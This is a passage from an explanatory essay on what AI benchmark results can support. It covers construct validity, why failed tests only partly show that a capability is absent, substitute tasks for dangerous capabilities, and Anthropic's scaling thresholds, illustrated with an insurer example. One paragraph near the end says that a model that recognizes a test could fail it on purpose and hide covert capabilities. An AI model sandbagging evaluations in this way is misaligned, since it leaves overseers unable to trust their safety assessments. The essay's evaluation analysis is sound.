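An insurer can run such a test because it has old pricing sheets, but many evaluators have only published benchmarks. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide which claims those benchmarks can support. It first asks whether the claim is about something people can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook algebra, or about a construct such as reasoning, and then how far the claim is from what the benchmark measured.

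Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, as their main example. To claim that a model can answer such questions, evaluators mainly need to show that GPQA covers the three subjects well and that the result holds in other settings. To claim that it can answer scientific questions in general, they also need evidence that GPQA scores predict results on an accepted standard, such as real graduate exams. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA. A claim about general reasoning needs still more evidence, including that GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning and do not mostly reflect memorized knowledge. Evaluators should also consider what will happen if people act on the claim, for example by replacing workers with a system that is only good at multiple-choice questions.

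Under this framework, if contest scores reliably predict how well models check pricing sheets, the insurer's analyst can use them without settling whether both tasks involve "mathematical reasoning". But someone must have measured performance on both tasks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the same framework to study whether people could lose control of AI systems, but leaves out the comparison with an accepted standard because none exists for properties such as situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

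Benchmark designers often leave users without the evidence they need. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks for language models from six leading conferences. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024 down to 2,189. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts then chose 445 for full review. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers claimed.

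Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as designers suggesting that their benchmark better reflected what users want, so the 53.4 percent does not mean that about half of the benchmarks are valid. The reviewers also had to use judgment. When two of them reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 16.0 percent is probably more dependable, since it is easier to see whether a paper contains a statistical test than whether its evidence is relevant. Neither figure covers benchmarks that companies released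 without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark designers:

1. Define what the benchmark measures.
2. Keep unrelated skills from affecting the score.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the drawbacks of any reused data.
5. Check for leaked questions.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the models' errors.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

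The third recommendation matters most for transfer. Bean and colleagues point out that the AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A score on those problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, and an insurer's figures are rarely that simple. Bean and colleagues also consider the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but want its designers to explain how it relates to logical reasoning more broadly.

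### Showing that a model cannot do something

An evaluator can show that a model is able to do a task by finding one setup in which it succeeds reliably without being given the answer, but showing that it is unable to requires ruling out every setup that might work. For example, an evaluator who had tested GPT-5.6 Sol only without tools might have missed that it could write formal Putnam proofs.

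A failure can also mean that the evaluator allowed too few attempts. Bean and colleagues describe work by Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from outputs that models rarely produced, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to on any one attempt. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's change log that some of its 2024 safety evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought this was unlikely to have made it substantially underestimate its models.

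Failed tests are still evidence that an ability is absent. Their strength depends on how likely the tests were to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has some ability, and that each setup has a 20 percent chance of bringing it out. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44

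After ten independent failures, 0.8 becomes 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, and the probability falls to about 10 percent. Ten failures on versions of the same prompt would lower the probability less, because they would probably have the same cause.

Someone buying a model can judge it by the setup they will use. For example, an insurer has good reason to reject a product that misses faults when staff use it with their usual tools and instructions, even if an expert could get better results from the same model. But someone judging whether criminals could misuse the model has to consider any setup that criminals might build.

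### Judging danger from substitute tasks

Evaluators have to use substitute tasks, such as harmless laboratory problems, to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because letting someone try would be unsafe. They then have to decide what the results imply about the dangerous task.

The insurer argues from success on a test to success at work, so the test must require everything the work requires. A safety evaluator who wants to show that a model is harmless makes the opposite inference, from failure on a substitute task to failure on the dangerous one, so the dangerous task must require everything the substitute requires. If the substitute has a difficult answer format, for instance, a model might fail it and still be able to help build the weapon.

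Doubting that a capability transfers is the cautious choice for the insurer but can be reckless for the safety evaluator. The insurer could lose money by overestimating transfer. If 10,000 drivers make 600 claims in a year instead of the expected 500, and the model doesn't detect that the estimate is out of date, the insurer pays an extra $200,000 at $2,000 per claim. The safety evaluator can cause harm by underestimating transfer. If a model does well on the harmless laboratory problems and the evaluator dismisses this as exam skill, the company might release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

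Companies face this problem when they set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its thresholds by what models could do in the world. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current on Anthropic's website on December 2. One threshold covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of causing catastrophic damage. Another covers automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

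These definitions don't include benchmark scores, and Anthropic says it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Leaving out scores prevents people from mistaking a high score on one test for the danger itself. However, it also leaves the company largely to judge for itself how much danger the test results indicate, and Anthropic acknowledges that different parties may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment.

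An earlier version of the policy tested autonomy more concretely, using tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Outsiders can check such a test more easily, but passing it would not show that a model could replace a research department. The agents that did all the engineering for two AI papers still produced papers that reviewers rejected. Failing the test is more informative, because a model that cannot do a day's work probably could not replace the researchers.

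As models improve, they pass these easier tests, and evaluators lose that reassurance. This may be one reason Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the AI research threshold it used at the time. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

A company can check the condition about doubling the speed of progress without a substitute task, because it can measure its own pace. METR's October estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before is evidence of this kind. It does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress made without significant help from AI. A company that waits until it can measure a doubling will learn of the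 danger only after research has sped up.

Some safety arguments depend directly on a model lacking a capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Anthropic acknowledges that it may underestimate both these capabilities and how often models recognize tests. A model that recognizes a test could fail it on purpose, so better prompts and tools might not reveal what it can do.

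### Rewriting a broad claim

Suppose that an insurer has tested a product on its own pricing sheets, and the analyst summarizes the result as "this model can reason about insurance". With invented results, a better version would be:

> We tested the model using version 2 of the product, our standard instructions and access to our claims database. It found the fault in 188 of 200 past car-insurance pricing sheets that each had one known fault, and wrongly reported a fault in 10 of 200 sound sheets. On similar sheets, it probably misses fewer than 10 percent of faults. We have not tested it on home insurance, on sheets with several faults or with later versions of the product.

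The false alarms matter because a model that reported a fault in every sheet would find all the real faults. Before researchers treat a difference in scores as a difference in capability, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks them to report how they interpret the score, which cases it covers, how they ran the test and what decision it will inform. The statement gives most of this, but the analyst should add the decision, such as whether to let the model choose which sheets staff check.

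Such a narrow claim may seem of little use, because companies buy general-purpose models partly to avoid testing every task separately, and the claim may be out of date as soon as the developer releases a new version.

But the narrow claim lets the insurer plan. If 20 of 1,000 similar sheets have a fault, the model would find about 19 of the faults and raise about 49 false alarms. Staff would check about 68 sheets instead of 1,000 and miss about one fault. The insurer can compare this with the cost and accuracy of its current checks, which it could not do if it knew only that the model "can reason about insurance".

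The objection is stronger when the insurer has to decide about home insurance before it can run a test. It then needs a forecast, which results on other tasks can inform. The insurer should keep this forecast separate from the test result and give it a wider margin of error, since the home-insurance sheets may require something that the car-insurance sheets did not.

A safety evaluator can make an accurate but narrow claim, such as "The model failed these 40 tasks in three setups", that is not enough to decide whether a company should release the model. The evaluator also has to estimate how likely those tests were to reveal a dangerous ability, and the company has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.
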